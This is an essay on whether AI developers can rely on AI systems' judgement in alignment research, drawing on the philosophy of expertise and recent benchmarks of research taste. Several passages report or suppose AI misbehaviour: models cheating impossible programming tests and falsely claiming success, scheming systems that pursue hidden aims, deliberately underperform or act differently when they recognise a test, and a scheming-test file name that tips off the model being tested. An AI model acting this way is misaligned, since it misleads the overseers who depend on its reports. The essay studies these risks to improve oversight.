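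Someone can score highly on this index and still be consistently wrong. A reviewer that scored every report by its length would distinguish between reports and never contradict itself, so its index would be infinite. Weiss and Shanteau accept that these two abilities are necessary for expertise but don't guarantee it. The problem is more serious for AI systems than for people. A person usually needs a stable understanding of a subject to give stable answers, while a company can make a model's answers nearly repeatable just by turning off the randomness in its text generation.

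Logical consistency across related questions is a more demanding kind of consistency, and harder to fake. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of whether a model's opinions on philosophical and similar questions fit together logically. The researchers might ask one copy of a model how likely A is, and another copy how likely it is that A and B are both true. The second figure should never be higher than the first. They generated almost 14,000 such constraints and scored models on 567 they had checked by hand. The best models fall well short of full consistency.

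Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency as a good reason not to trust a model's reasoning on a set of questions. They don't say that a consistent model is right, and a model that stuck to a false theory or a lie could pass a consistency test. These tests are therefore useful for rejecting advisers, but a pass is only a weak reason to accept one.

### Which parts of alignment research have a test

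Alignment research includes different kinds of work, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes by how people judge them. In what he calls number-go-up work, they ask whether a score improved. In normal science, they ask whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, experiments and proofs can settle little, so people have to rely on thinking about the question. His main examples are philosophy and predictions about the distant future, and he considers humanity's record of reaching agreement in such fields much weaker than in the other two kinds of research.

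Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, so he is hopeful about automating it. AI systems have already done well on alignment problems that come with a score. He also thinks large numbers of automated researchers doing experimental work could help with the conceptual part, by finding better ways to supervise AI systems and by studying how AI behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. He finds some reassurance in the fact that many industries will need to evaluate AI work, so the problem will attract a lot of effort. That reassurance is limited, because a mistake in alignment research could do far more harm than one elsewhere.

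In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Experts reliably agree on whether someone has done a crisp task well, such as proving a theorem, but reasonable experts may disagree about a fuzzy one, such as deciding what a paper's results imply. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can recognise a picture of a bus, even though nobody can fully specify what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones where human judgement is also systematically flawed.

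Whole scientific communities have been systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on later work to expose its mistakes in this way, because a mistake might not come to light until a dangerous system is already in use.

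They and Carlsmith disagree less than it seems. Carlsmith is optimistic mainly about experiments, while they are concerned about what people conclude from experiments. In the developers' case, "the trained model told no lies in 2,000 test conversations" is a finding of normal science. To conclude from this that the method will work on a more capable successor, someone has to judge how closely the test conversations resemble situations nobody has seen. Even the experiment involved fuzzy decisions, such as which kinds of lie to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous answer.

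### Why AI mistakes may be harder to spot

Human researchers also make mistakes on fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to find, besides the shared training that makes different copies err together.

Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an AI system makes ten obvious mistakes and ten subtle ones per 100 reports, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or ten in total. If training then eliminates each kind of mistake in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, one obvious mistake and nine subtle ones remain. Reviewers will now find about two mistakes per 100 reports instead of ten, and may conclude that the system has become five times as reliable. But the number they miss has fallen only from ten to about eight.

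AI systems also make mistakes that people are unlikely to make, and so are unlikely to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that saves a test for hidden aims in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name that reveals the test to the model being tested. They add that AI systems may produce more evidence than anyone can read, and may eventually use arguments that no person can follow.

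There is some evidence that AI models are less honest on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite results on impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from earlier in 2026, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Programming tests can at least reveal this behaviour. If developers gave an AI researcher an unsolvable conceptual problem, they might receive a confident answer and have no test that could show it was wrong.

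### Using experts' opinions as the answer key

When nobody knows the right answers, developers could check whether an AI system agrees with experienced researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) applies this check to proposed AI safety experiments, because choosing a poor project can waste months.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with four people scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Afterwards, the figure was 68% for judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident, and no better than chance for the others.

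Recordings of the discussions help explain this. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Researchers can quickly correct a misreading by talking, but they can't settle what future AI systems will be like that way.

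The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these verdicts 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models' scores were all compatible with guessing.

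With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of the models means little. The test's design may also explain some of the gap between models and people. Fable 5's choices matched the researchers' on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies a match on only about a quarter of the other 18. In those 18, both proposals answered the same question, and the models tended to pick the more direct answer, although their instructions said not to focus on directness. The researchers had also discussed the proposals with a colleague, which the models could not do.

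### What agreement with untested experts can show

Nobody has checked whether the ten researchers' favourite proposals lead to better research. The researchers' agreement gives some indication of how accurate they might be, but only with further assumptions.

Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, every researcher picks it with the same probability *e*, and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

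*e*² + (1 − *e*)² = 0.77.

This equation has two solutions, 0.87 and 0.13, so agreement alone cannot distinguish researchers who are right 87% of the time from researchers who are wrong 87% of the time. An AI model that agrees with the researchers 60% of the time is right about 64% of the time in the first case and about 36% of the time in the second.

The assumption of independence matters even more. Ten people in the same small field have read the same papers and may share the same mistakes, as the physicists who believed in the aether did. If they were right only 60% of the time, but tended to be wrong together, they could still agree on 77% of pairs. A model that was always right would then agree with them 60% of the time, as Fable 5 did. Fable 5's handling of the 18 pairs makes this a far-fetched explanation of its score, but the example shows that a low score does not prove bad judgement.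 A model could also get a high score just by learning the field's fashions.

Another experiment did compare researchers' opinions of proposals with results. In 2024 Si, Yang and Hashimoto found that researchers in language technology rated AI-written ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea and write a short paper about it, which reviewers scored without knowing where the idea came from. Scores fell much further for the AI ideas than for the human ones, and the AI ideas lost their earlier advantage. Experts had been overrating AI proposals in their own field, as one would expect of systems trained to write text that people like. The reviewers' scores are also opinions, but they are better evidence because they judge finished experiments rather than plans.

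Asking experts to judge arguments may be safer than asking for verdicts. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that philosophers who disagree about a conclusion often agree about which objections to it are good. One example in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
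2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that the argument's first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 rated this objection 0.9 out of 1 for strength, but three human experts gave it almost no credit, because reporting that someone holds a moral belief is an ordinary description. The real problem is the second premise, which in effect says that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

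The explanation here lets careful readers see why the experts are right without taking their word for it, and so gives them what Goldman calls direct justification. The ratings are still mostly one person's, since Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in the current version of the dataset. But several people independently rated some of the arguments, and they agreed with each other more than models agree with people.

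Cooper and colleagues combine these ratings with the consistency test and a set of questions about decision theory. Guessing scores 0 points, and they think the most a model could achieve is about 91. Claude Opus 5 had the best score in August, 73.6, but performed near chance on TASTE. Either the two tests measure different skills or one of them measures its skill badly, so the developers could not treat a high score on one as proof of good judgement in general.

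### Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over

AI systems do much better at research that is scored by its results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems of the kind AI companies work on. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI programmer ran the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. The score depended on how much computing the researcher needed to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

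AI systems may have good judgement only where they have had feedback, but the two benchmarks also test different skills. Sherburn gave the models a problem and tested how they investigated it, while TASTE tested judgement about which problem and approach were worth pursuing. A person can be much better at one than at the other.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tested the choice of problems differently. They had six models write over 90,000 proposals based on the research literature as it stood in 2025, and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions that researchers took but did much worse on specific approaches. This measure needs no panel of raters, but it penalises a model for having a better idea than the field did, such as rejecting the aether in 1880.

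Good benchmark results also carry over imperfectly to ordinary work. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its index of general ability, on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what a user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one writer's impression, but it resembles the uneven expertise Kahneman and Klein warned about.

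Developers can study carry-over directly by training a system on one kind of checkable task and testing it on another, much as they could test whether a system trained on old research can rediscover later results. But these experiments can only test tasks that someone can check, so extending their results to uncheckable tasks is itself a fuzzy judgement. Carlsmith also points out that a system with aims of its own may deliberately do worse in some areas than in others, which would make comparisons between them misleading.

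### Testing for wisdom

Ryan Greenblatt discusses what developers would need before handing this work over almost entirely, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). He argues that it would not be enough for the AI systems to be free of hidden aims. They would also have to be wise, by which he means that they form sound beliefs even in areas where feedback is poor or absent. He wants developers to test for this and to improve it deliberately, because training that raises general ability may leave it behind. The abilities he lists include:

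- doing messy conceptual work well;
- anticipating safety problems;
- making good strategic decisions under great uncertainty.

Greenblatt hopes the first systems would not need to be perfect. If they were wise and well-intentioned enough, they would make their successors more so, and those successors would improve the next generation. He calls this a "Basin of Good Deference". It is the hopeful counterpart of Nguyen's runaway echo chamber. In the simple model of a seeker, the two were the same process on either side of 50%. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says it could be very hard to get into. He also admits that even the AI systems themselves might find it difficult to measure whether a system is good enough.

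The tests are crucial, but expert ratings, consistency scores and forecasts all leave gaps. Redwood Research also assumes for most of its discussion that someone has separately dealt with scheming (the covert pursuit of hidden aims) and with systems that behave differently because they recognise a test.

Some of Greenblatt's suggestions reduce how much developers have to establish through testing. He would hand work over to systems only slightly more capable than the task requires, because weaker systems are easier to supervise and less likely to scheme. Developers could also defer to a system on some tasks and not others. If it seemed good at designing experiments but poor at strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions until a later system was better at them. But developers would need to know where the system's skill ends, and they are least likely to know this where success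 has no agreed test.

### Deferring about right and wrong

An overall judgement about safety usually contains a moral question, such as how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it. Many philosophers think there is something wrong with settling such questions on an expert's word. McGrath discusses this in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009). Nobody finds it odd to believe a chemist about a compound, but most people find it strange if someone who knows all the relevant facts about farming believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so. This difference is puzzling if there are moral facts that some people know better than others.

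Part of the explanation may be that nobody can identify the experts. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath points out that we can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but we can't check a moral adviser's views in the same way because we have no independent access to moral truth. We can only compare the adviser's views with our own, as Nguyen's seeker does.

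Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and other people pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. Despite their training, the philosophers were influenced by the order about as much as everyone else. By Weiss and Shanteau's standard, this counts against the philosophers' expertise on those cases. AI models have the same weakness when they judge research proposals. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points.

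Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that a person who accepts a moral verdict on trust, even from a reliable adviser, does not understand why it is true and so cannot apply the reasons to a new case. If the developers accept an AI system's verdict that a 1% risk is acceptable but do not understand the reasons, they will not know whether the verdict still holds when the product has ten times as many users.

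In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), Enoch argues that you should defer to a friend if you know they are less likely than you to be wrong about whether an action would wrong someone. Following your own judgement instead would expose other people to a greater risk of being wronged, and wanting to work things out for yourself is a poor excuse for that. The argument is strong when you do know that the friend is more reliable. The developers do not know this about their AI system, and McGrath's point is that they would struggle to find out.

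Developers can still learn from an AI system, which might mention a group of people they had forgotten or show that two of their principles conflict. They could assess either point for themselves, but they should be careful even then, given how persuasive AI systems are when told to defend a position. Greenblatt would have people keep control of long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern the world, while AI systems handle the research. The two are hard to separate completely because technical work involves moral decisions. For instance, setting the pass mark for a deception test partly means deciding how much deception users should have to put up with, though a report may present it as a technical detail.

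## Whether non-experts can apply these tests at all

Records, arguments, agreement and interests help a novice only if the novice can interpret them correctly. Anderson (2011) argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can do this, even for a subject as technical as climate science. Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that when experts seriously disagree, interpreting this evidence requires the expertise that a novice lacks. If Levy is right, how well the developers can apply these tests depends on how much they already know about the work they are judging.

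### Anderson's case for the ordinary citizen

Anderson is concerned with voters, who have to choose between policies based on research they cannot assess. She thinks they can usually decide what to believe by deciding whom to believe, and offers four tests:

- Expertise: she ranks people on eight levels, from laypeople up to the leaders of a field, and gives far more weight to those who actively publish research in it.
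- Honesty: a voter should look for conflicts of interest, faked or cherry-picked data, and misrepresentation of opponents.
- Epistemic responsibility: trustworthy experts submit their work to peer review, share their data and respond to objections.
- Consensus: surveys of papers, surveys of experts and statements by scientific academies show whether trustworthy experts agree. Until they do, a voter should suspend judgement.

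In one of Anderson's examples, someone who rejects evolution says there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. Anyone can see that this is not an answer. If the denier had instead replied that two of the animals were reptiles, the reply would at least have had the form of an answer, and Anderson accepts that a layperson could not have faulted it. A layperson can therefore use the test to identify people who ignore objections, but not people who answer them badly.

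To show how easy the tests are to apply, Anderson searched the web for "global warming" and followed links from the Wikipedia article. They led to a survey of scientific papers in which 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. In another survey, 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change said that human activity was a significant cause. A petition against the consensus reportedly had 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 of the signatories claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* randomly sampled 30 signatories who claimed a doctorate in climate science and found one active researcher.

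Yet between 2007 and 2010, the share of Americans who believed that human activity had caused global warming fell from 61% to 50%. Anderson concludes that people can judge scientists but often aren't disposed to. She blames misleading news reports, segregation by political opinion, and people's tendency to trust experts whose conclusions suit their values. In an experiment she cites, Kahan and colleagues asked people whether authors with strong academic credentials were trustworthy experts. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values said yes, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When the author called the risk low, the figures were 51% and 86%.

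These people had seen the credentials and still disagreed about whom to trust. Worsnip points out in *Deference to Experts* that Anderson's criteria mostly identify people whom institutions recognise as experts. This recognition is easy to see but doesn't guarantee reliability, and it won't persuade someone who thinks the institutions are biased.

### Levy's argument

Levy accepts that the criteria are sound and that people use them. He doubts that they can help someone who does not already know whom to trust:

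1. In a lasting dispute, both sides seem to meet the criteria. Opponents of climate science, for example, had the support of Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.
2. To find out which side really meets them, one has to know the field. Even a track record can be hard to read. Researchers still dispute how the 2008 recession affected death rates, so a novice can hardly score economists who warned that lockdowns would cost lives.
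3. Experts who judge questions outside their own field are unreliable, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. A novice who tries to judge between experts will be at least as unreliable.
4. Novices can therefore use the criteria only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities, for instance, will trust the people to whom universities give degrees.
5. If their original sources are bad, the criteria will lead them to more bad sources.

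Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they are sufficiently independent. Anyone can look up the 97% figure for climate scientists, but a clever sceptic will accept it and say that the scientists are just following each other. A novice who looks for signs of this will find them everywhere. Scientists rely on co-authors whose work they could not repeat, and dismiss lines of research because others in the field have abandoned them. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust. Much of this dependence is good practice, because nobody could do science without it. The novice therefore has to decide how much is too much. Levy argues that the answer varies between fields, and even within them, so only someone who knows the field can tell.

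The absence of dissenting papers does not settle the matter either. Anderson takes it as evidence that sceptics can't or won't meet the standards of peer review, while sceptics say journals keep them out. Suppose that fair journals would contain no dissenting papers 90% of the time if the theory were true and 10% of the time if it were false, while biased journals would never contain any. A novice who starts with even odds on the theory and is 90% sure the journals are fair should become about 83% confident in it. A novice who is only 10% sure they are fair should become about 52% confident. Both reason correctly from the same fact, and their conclusions differ only because one initially trusted the journals more.

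Someone who starts with bad sources may even do worse by checking an expert's credentials. According to Levy, organisations that spread doubt about science create their own institutions and prizes. A viewer who trusts a misleading news channel might look up a scientist it interviewed, find an award from an institute that the channel also recommends, and become more confident in a false claim. Levy thinks viewers of Fox News and readers of the *New York Times* choose experts in similar ways. Few in either group check anyone's record, and both groups respond reasonably to the cues their source provides.

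Levy thinks novices can still gain knowledge by trusting good sources, even if they could not prove to a sceptic that the sources are good. That may be enough for citizens who happen to trust good universities, but developers need to find out whether their trust in an AI system is well placed.

### How much a partial test is worth

The criteria can be useful without settling every dispute, and Levy agrees that they filter out some bad advice. Grundmann describes a case in which they would have helped. On a German talk show in January 2019, a chest specialist and an epidemiologist debated the dangers of nitrogen oxides, which diesel cars emit. The specialist, who played down the danger, was quick-witted. The epidemiologist argued awkwardly and cited countless studies, and viewers did not know whom to believe. Grundmann says a quick look at Wikipedia would have shown that only the epidemiologist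 had researched nitrogen oxides, and that the great majority of experts took the same side.

Levy could reply that this works only for people who trust Wikipedia and the research community. He also suggests that if a criterion could easily settle a dispute, people would usually have used it already. This may explain why old disputes last, but it doesn't apply to new ones. If the developers disagree about an AI system's report, nobody has yet tried the simple checks, and these may be enough to settle the matter.

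*Misplaced trust in expertise* helps show which mistakes simple checks can prevent. The paper argues that people often look for an expert but choose the wrong one, and notes that American adults' confidence in scientists hardly changed between 2016 and 2021. It distinguishes fake experts, who lack competence, from rogue experts, who are competent but systematically give unreliable advice. Anyone can discover that Del Bigtree, who campaigns against vaccines, is a film and television producer with no medical training. But the paper also lists Luc Montagnier, who won the Nobel Prize in medicine, among those who promoted false claims about COVID-19 and its vaccines.

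Suppose that of 100 people who claim to be experts, 50 are genuine, 40 are fake and 10 are rogue, and that a credential check passes 90% of the genuine and rogue experts and 10% of the fake ones. It will pass 45 genuine experts, 9 rogues and 4 fakes, so the share who are genuine rises from 50% to 78%. But the check doesn't help a novice choose between a genuine expert and a rogue. A capable AI researcher with aims of its own would be a rogue rather than a fake, because its competence would be real.

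Institutions could also apply the criteria on the novice's behalf. Levy recommends changing what novices see, so that reliable sources reach more people and genuine experts are more visible than charlatans. He compares this with the trade associations and stock exchanges that helped people do business with strangers as societies grew. Journalists could do some of this work. The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, covers Anderson's criteria in a paper for them. An institution can hire people who know the field, which a novice usually can't. But the novice still has to trust the institution, and Levy warns that governments and companies might abuse the power to decide who looks reliable. This solution also fails if nobody the institution could hire knows enough to apply the criteria.

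### Developers are not quite novices

The developers know much more about machine learning than most voters know about climate science. Goldman accepts that some novices know more than others, and Levy notes that judging between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one. The developers also know enough to use Kitcher's direct calibration, rating an adviser by how well its views match their own.

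Suppose a developer answers a set of yes-or-no questions about her field and compares her answers with an AI system's. If she is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, she will agree with a perfect system on 90% of the questions and with an 80%-accurate system on 74%. She can easily detect that difference. On harder questions, where she is right only 60% of the time, the figures are 60% and 56%. If she is just guessing, she will agree with either system half the time. Direct calibration therefore becomes less useful as the questions get harder for her, which is when she most needs help.

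It also rewards flattery, because a system that had learned to predict her opinions could agree with her every time, while a perfect system would disagree whenever she was wrong.

Indirect calibration, through people she has already rated, lets her draw on colleagues who know more than she does about subjects such as a model's internal computations. But the chain has to start with someone who can answer some of the questions. If she rates one AI system directly and then lets it rate a more capable one, she is extending her trust in the way Levy describes.

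### Knowing a field without practising it

People can also understand a field without doing its work. *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists Collins and Evans, distinguished this knowledge, now called interactional expertise, from the contributory expertise of people who practise. Their *Expertise Revisited I* (2015) explains that someone can acquire interactional expertise by spending enough time talking with practitioners. *Experiments with interactional expertise*, by Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), says that peer reviewers communicate through it.

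Collins spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves. He could not do their calculations or help build their detectors, but he learned to discuss their work. Collins (2016) describes two tests of this knowledge in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*. In the first, he and a physicist answered seven technical questions, and nine other physicists tried to identify Collins from the answers. Seven could not tell, and the other two chose wrongly.

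In the second test, in 2015, several groups answered eight questions. Markers who did not know who wrote each answer gave it between one and four points, so the maximum total was 32.

| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
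| Other physicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |

The markers in the last column could not tell experts from non-experts, as Levy would expect. General scientific training was not enough either. Collins later asked two physicists from another university to mark the answers, and one of them gave nearly random marks. The test involved few people, so it gives only a rough idea of how much a marker needs to know.

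Human alignment researchers are currently somewhere between novice and expert. They have contributory expertise in the experiments they still design and run. They are more like Collins among the physicists when they read and discuss reports of work done by AI systems. His results suggest that someone in this position can tell good answers from bad ones.

### Why that position weakens

Interactional expertise fades without regular contact with the field. By 2015 Collins was attending only about one meeting a year. When he marked the answers about why a future detector should be underground, he thought he was right and the physicists were wrong. He did not notice that his knowledge was out of date until, after many inquiries, he learned that his explanation had been correct ten years earlier but physicists had since changed their minds.

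Collins felt the loss most when judging people. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper linking gamma-ray bursts to gravitational waves he claimed to have found. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility. To an outsider, the paper looks like a possible Nobel-winning discovery. In September 2015, when detectors picked up a promising signal, Collins saved emails from 45 people over two days and roughly knew only 20 of them. He thinks he would have known around 40 a few years earlier. Learning whom to take seriously takes years, whereas he could fill technical gaps with a short conversation.

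Collins's knowledge faded over about a decade, but AI researchers' human colleagues could lose touch with the research much faster. The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Companies also replace their models too often for anyone to get to know one over several years.

Catching up with the field may also be harder. Collins and Evans suggest that a person's command of a field's language decays or becomes distorted without contact with people who do the work. Collins could go back to the physicists, who had no obvious reason to mislead him. If AI systems run nearly all the experiments, human researchers will have to update their knowledge by talking to the systems they are supposed to judge. A system that made a certain kind of mistake could then teach them to see that kind of mistake as reasonable.

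Developers could slow this down by continuing to do some of the research themselves. They could also measure it by adapting Collins's test. Researchers would mark answers about an AI-run project, and some of the answers would contain planted mistakes. If they gave similar marks to the good and bad answers, as the last group of social scientists did, they would have become novices.

### Starting without a trusted adviser

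Levy advises novices to trust well, but admits that this advice may not be very useful. It also assumes that they already have a good source. No AI system has yet earned that kind of trust on whether its successors are safe, and human researchers often disagree about such questions. Extra criteria will not help if each one relies on one unproven source to justify trusting another.

A chain of AI models that each approve the next would be especially risky. Suppose developers are 80% sure that the first model has good judgement, and each model with good judgement has a 95% chance of choosing a successor that also has it. If good judgement never returns once lost, the tenth successor has only a 48% chance of having it, even though each successor passed its predecessor's review.

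People can sometimes build trust without relying on earlier trust. Levy accepts that a car owner can compare two mechanics' repair records. Developers can similarly build some trust in an AI system by checking its work where they can, and they can run experiments on it that no voter could run on a climate scientist, such as planting flaws or comparing copies. But to rely on the system for a question they can't check, they have to judge whether it is similar enough to the ones they could check. Levy's objection applies to this judgement, because it takes knowledge of the field to tell whether planted flaws resemble real ones. Human researchers still have some of that knowledge, so they should make as many of these judgements as possible before they lose it.

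Anderson tells voters to suspend judgement until trustworthy experts agree. Developers without a trusted adviser can do the same, but they would also have to hold off on using the new training method, because releasing a model trained with it would be acting as if they believed the report.

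## How much of one's own judgement to give up

Suppose developers have established that their AI system judges training methods better than they do. The system reports that a new method is safe, but they still suspect it isn't. They could drop their own opinion, or treat the report as strong evidence and weigh it against their suspicion.

Linda Zagzebski recommends giving up one's own judgement. She adapted her view from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, and Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, calls it preemptionism. On this view, an authority's belief gives the listener a reason that replaces the listener's own reasons instead of being added to them. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, illustrates this with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the law requires it. The driver still knows about the fine,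 but doesn't weigh it or being late when deciding to stop.

### The track-record argument

The main argument for preemption is that it makes the listener right more often. Suppose the system is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, the developers are right on 60%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, the two agree on 58 and are both right on 54 of those. On the 42 where they disagree, the system is right 36 times, or 86% of the time, and the developers are right six times.

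Developers who always follow the system will be right 90 times. If they overrule it in a third of the disagreements, with no special insight into which ones, they will be right only 80 times. Raz argues that a listener who gives the authority extra weight but still sometimes sides against it will make some of the extra errors they would have made alone. Zagzebski also cites experiments with a light that flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time, while people bet on green about 75% of the time and are right only about 63% of the time.

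But as Lackey points out, this argument supports following the authority without showing that one should set one's own reasons aside. A listener who treated the authority's word as evidence strong enough to always outweigh their own reasons would be right just as often.

The two policies differ in how confident they leave the listener. In the example, the system is right 93% of the time when the developers agree with it and 86% when they don't. Developers who ignored their own opinion would be 90% confident in both cases. If they need to be 92% sure before using a method, they should use it only when they agree with the system, even though the system is probably right in both cases.

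Preemptionists reply that an authority has usually already considered the listener's reasons, so weighing them again would count them twice. If so, the developers' errors are not independent of the system's, and both figures move back towards 90%. Both figures are also 90% if the developers are only guessing. Jäger describes moderate critics who accept preemption in roughly that situation, where the listener has no idea of the answer and the authority is known to be highly reliable.

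Lackey also suggests following the authority except when one is certain that it is wrong, which can work better than following it every time. Suppose the developers' 60% comes from 20 questions that they can check and always get right, and 80 on which they guess. If they trusted themselves on the 20 and the system on the 80, they would be right 92 times. If they felt certain about the 20 but were right on only 16 of them, they would be right 88 times and would do better to defer throughout.

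Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, who defend preemption, answer that a question is no longer in the authority's domain once a layperson can settle it equally well. Jäger finds this odd, because an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible would lose their authority on the matter as soon as a layperson looked up and saw it. On either view, the developers should believe their own check when it is better than the system's.

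### When an authority goes bad

Zagzebski considers a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. She says that the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority, because the patient is surer that this is too many pills than that the doctor is a good guide. Lackey objects that the advice seems absurd only because of what the patient already knows about pills, and under preemption the patient should not use that knowledge. If the patient may use it to decide whether the doctor is still an authority, then the patient is weighing evidence after all.

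Grundmann thinks laypeople can stop trusting an authority for reasons from outside its field. Other authorities may disagree with it, it may make logical mistakes, or its claims may conflict with what is known in other fields. Jäger replies that a bad authority may show none of these signs. An AI's slanted safety report could easily be logically sound and consistent with everything else the developers know, and the only other systems able to assess it might be copies of that AI.

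Preemption also makes it harder to recover from a mistake. According to Lackey, people who rely on an authority have no need to gather evidence or consider opposing views, so they have little to fall back on if they later reject that authority. A company would be in this position if its researchers stopped doing their own experiments and later discovered that the company's AI system had misled them.

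Lackey proposes instead that we treat every expert as an adviser. Jurors treat expert witnesses this way. They hear experts from both sides and weigh the testimony with the rest of the evidence, and nobody tells them that it replaces that evidence. A good adviser also explains the subject, answers questions and takes the listener's concerns seriously, and Lackey thinks novices can see who does this well even if they can't tell who is right.

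This rule works better for weighing advice than for choosing an adviser. AI systems explain things fluently even when they have been told which side to defend, so a patient and clear explanation is weak evidence that a report is true. Weighing advice can also go wrong when the listener is biased. Lackey's own example is someone who knows they are bad at noticing sexism. They should probably take a perceptive colleague's word, because further reflection would have the same blind spots. Developers eager to release a model may likewise find reasons to discount a warning they ought to accept.

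### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to AI systems that outperform human experts. He thinks the objections to preemption are stronger for AI because an impressive record can make a system seem infallible, the system shows no hesitation or self-doubt, and a user who replaces their own reasons with an unexplained output has no reasons left. The last two points apply more to a program that classifies X-rays than to an AI researcher, which can write pages of reasons and caveats, though those pages may not reflect how it reached its conclusion.

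Lange proposes that users defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, but withhold or reconsider their deference if any of these conditions holds:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. Evidence suggests that the system is systematically biased or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

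Jäger retells a story that illustrates the fourth condition. The philosopher Józef Bocheński, as a trainee pilot, carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him, though the instructor may never have considered his reasons. Users of an AI system can do better by giving it the missing evidence and asking again, as Lange suggests. They should present the evidence neutrally, since a sycophantic system might change its answer just because the user seemed unhappy with it.

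For the developers, the first condition alone rules out deference on whether the successor is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* explains that researchers can't measure safety directly, because they can't safely put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to study stand-ins, such as honesty in tests. People could validate a system's judgement about the stand-ins, but that would not validate its judgement about how a more capable model will behave when the danger is real. Lange says that few current systems meet his requirements, though he thinks some medical-imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical trials on a narrow task.

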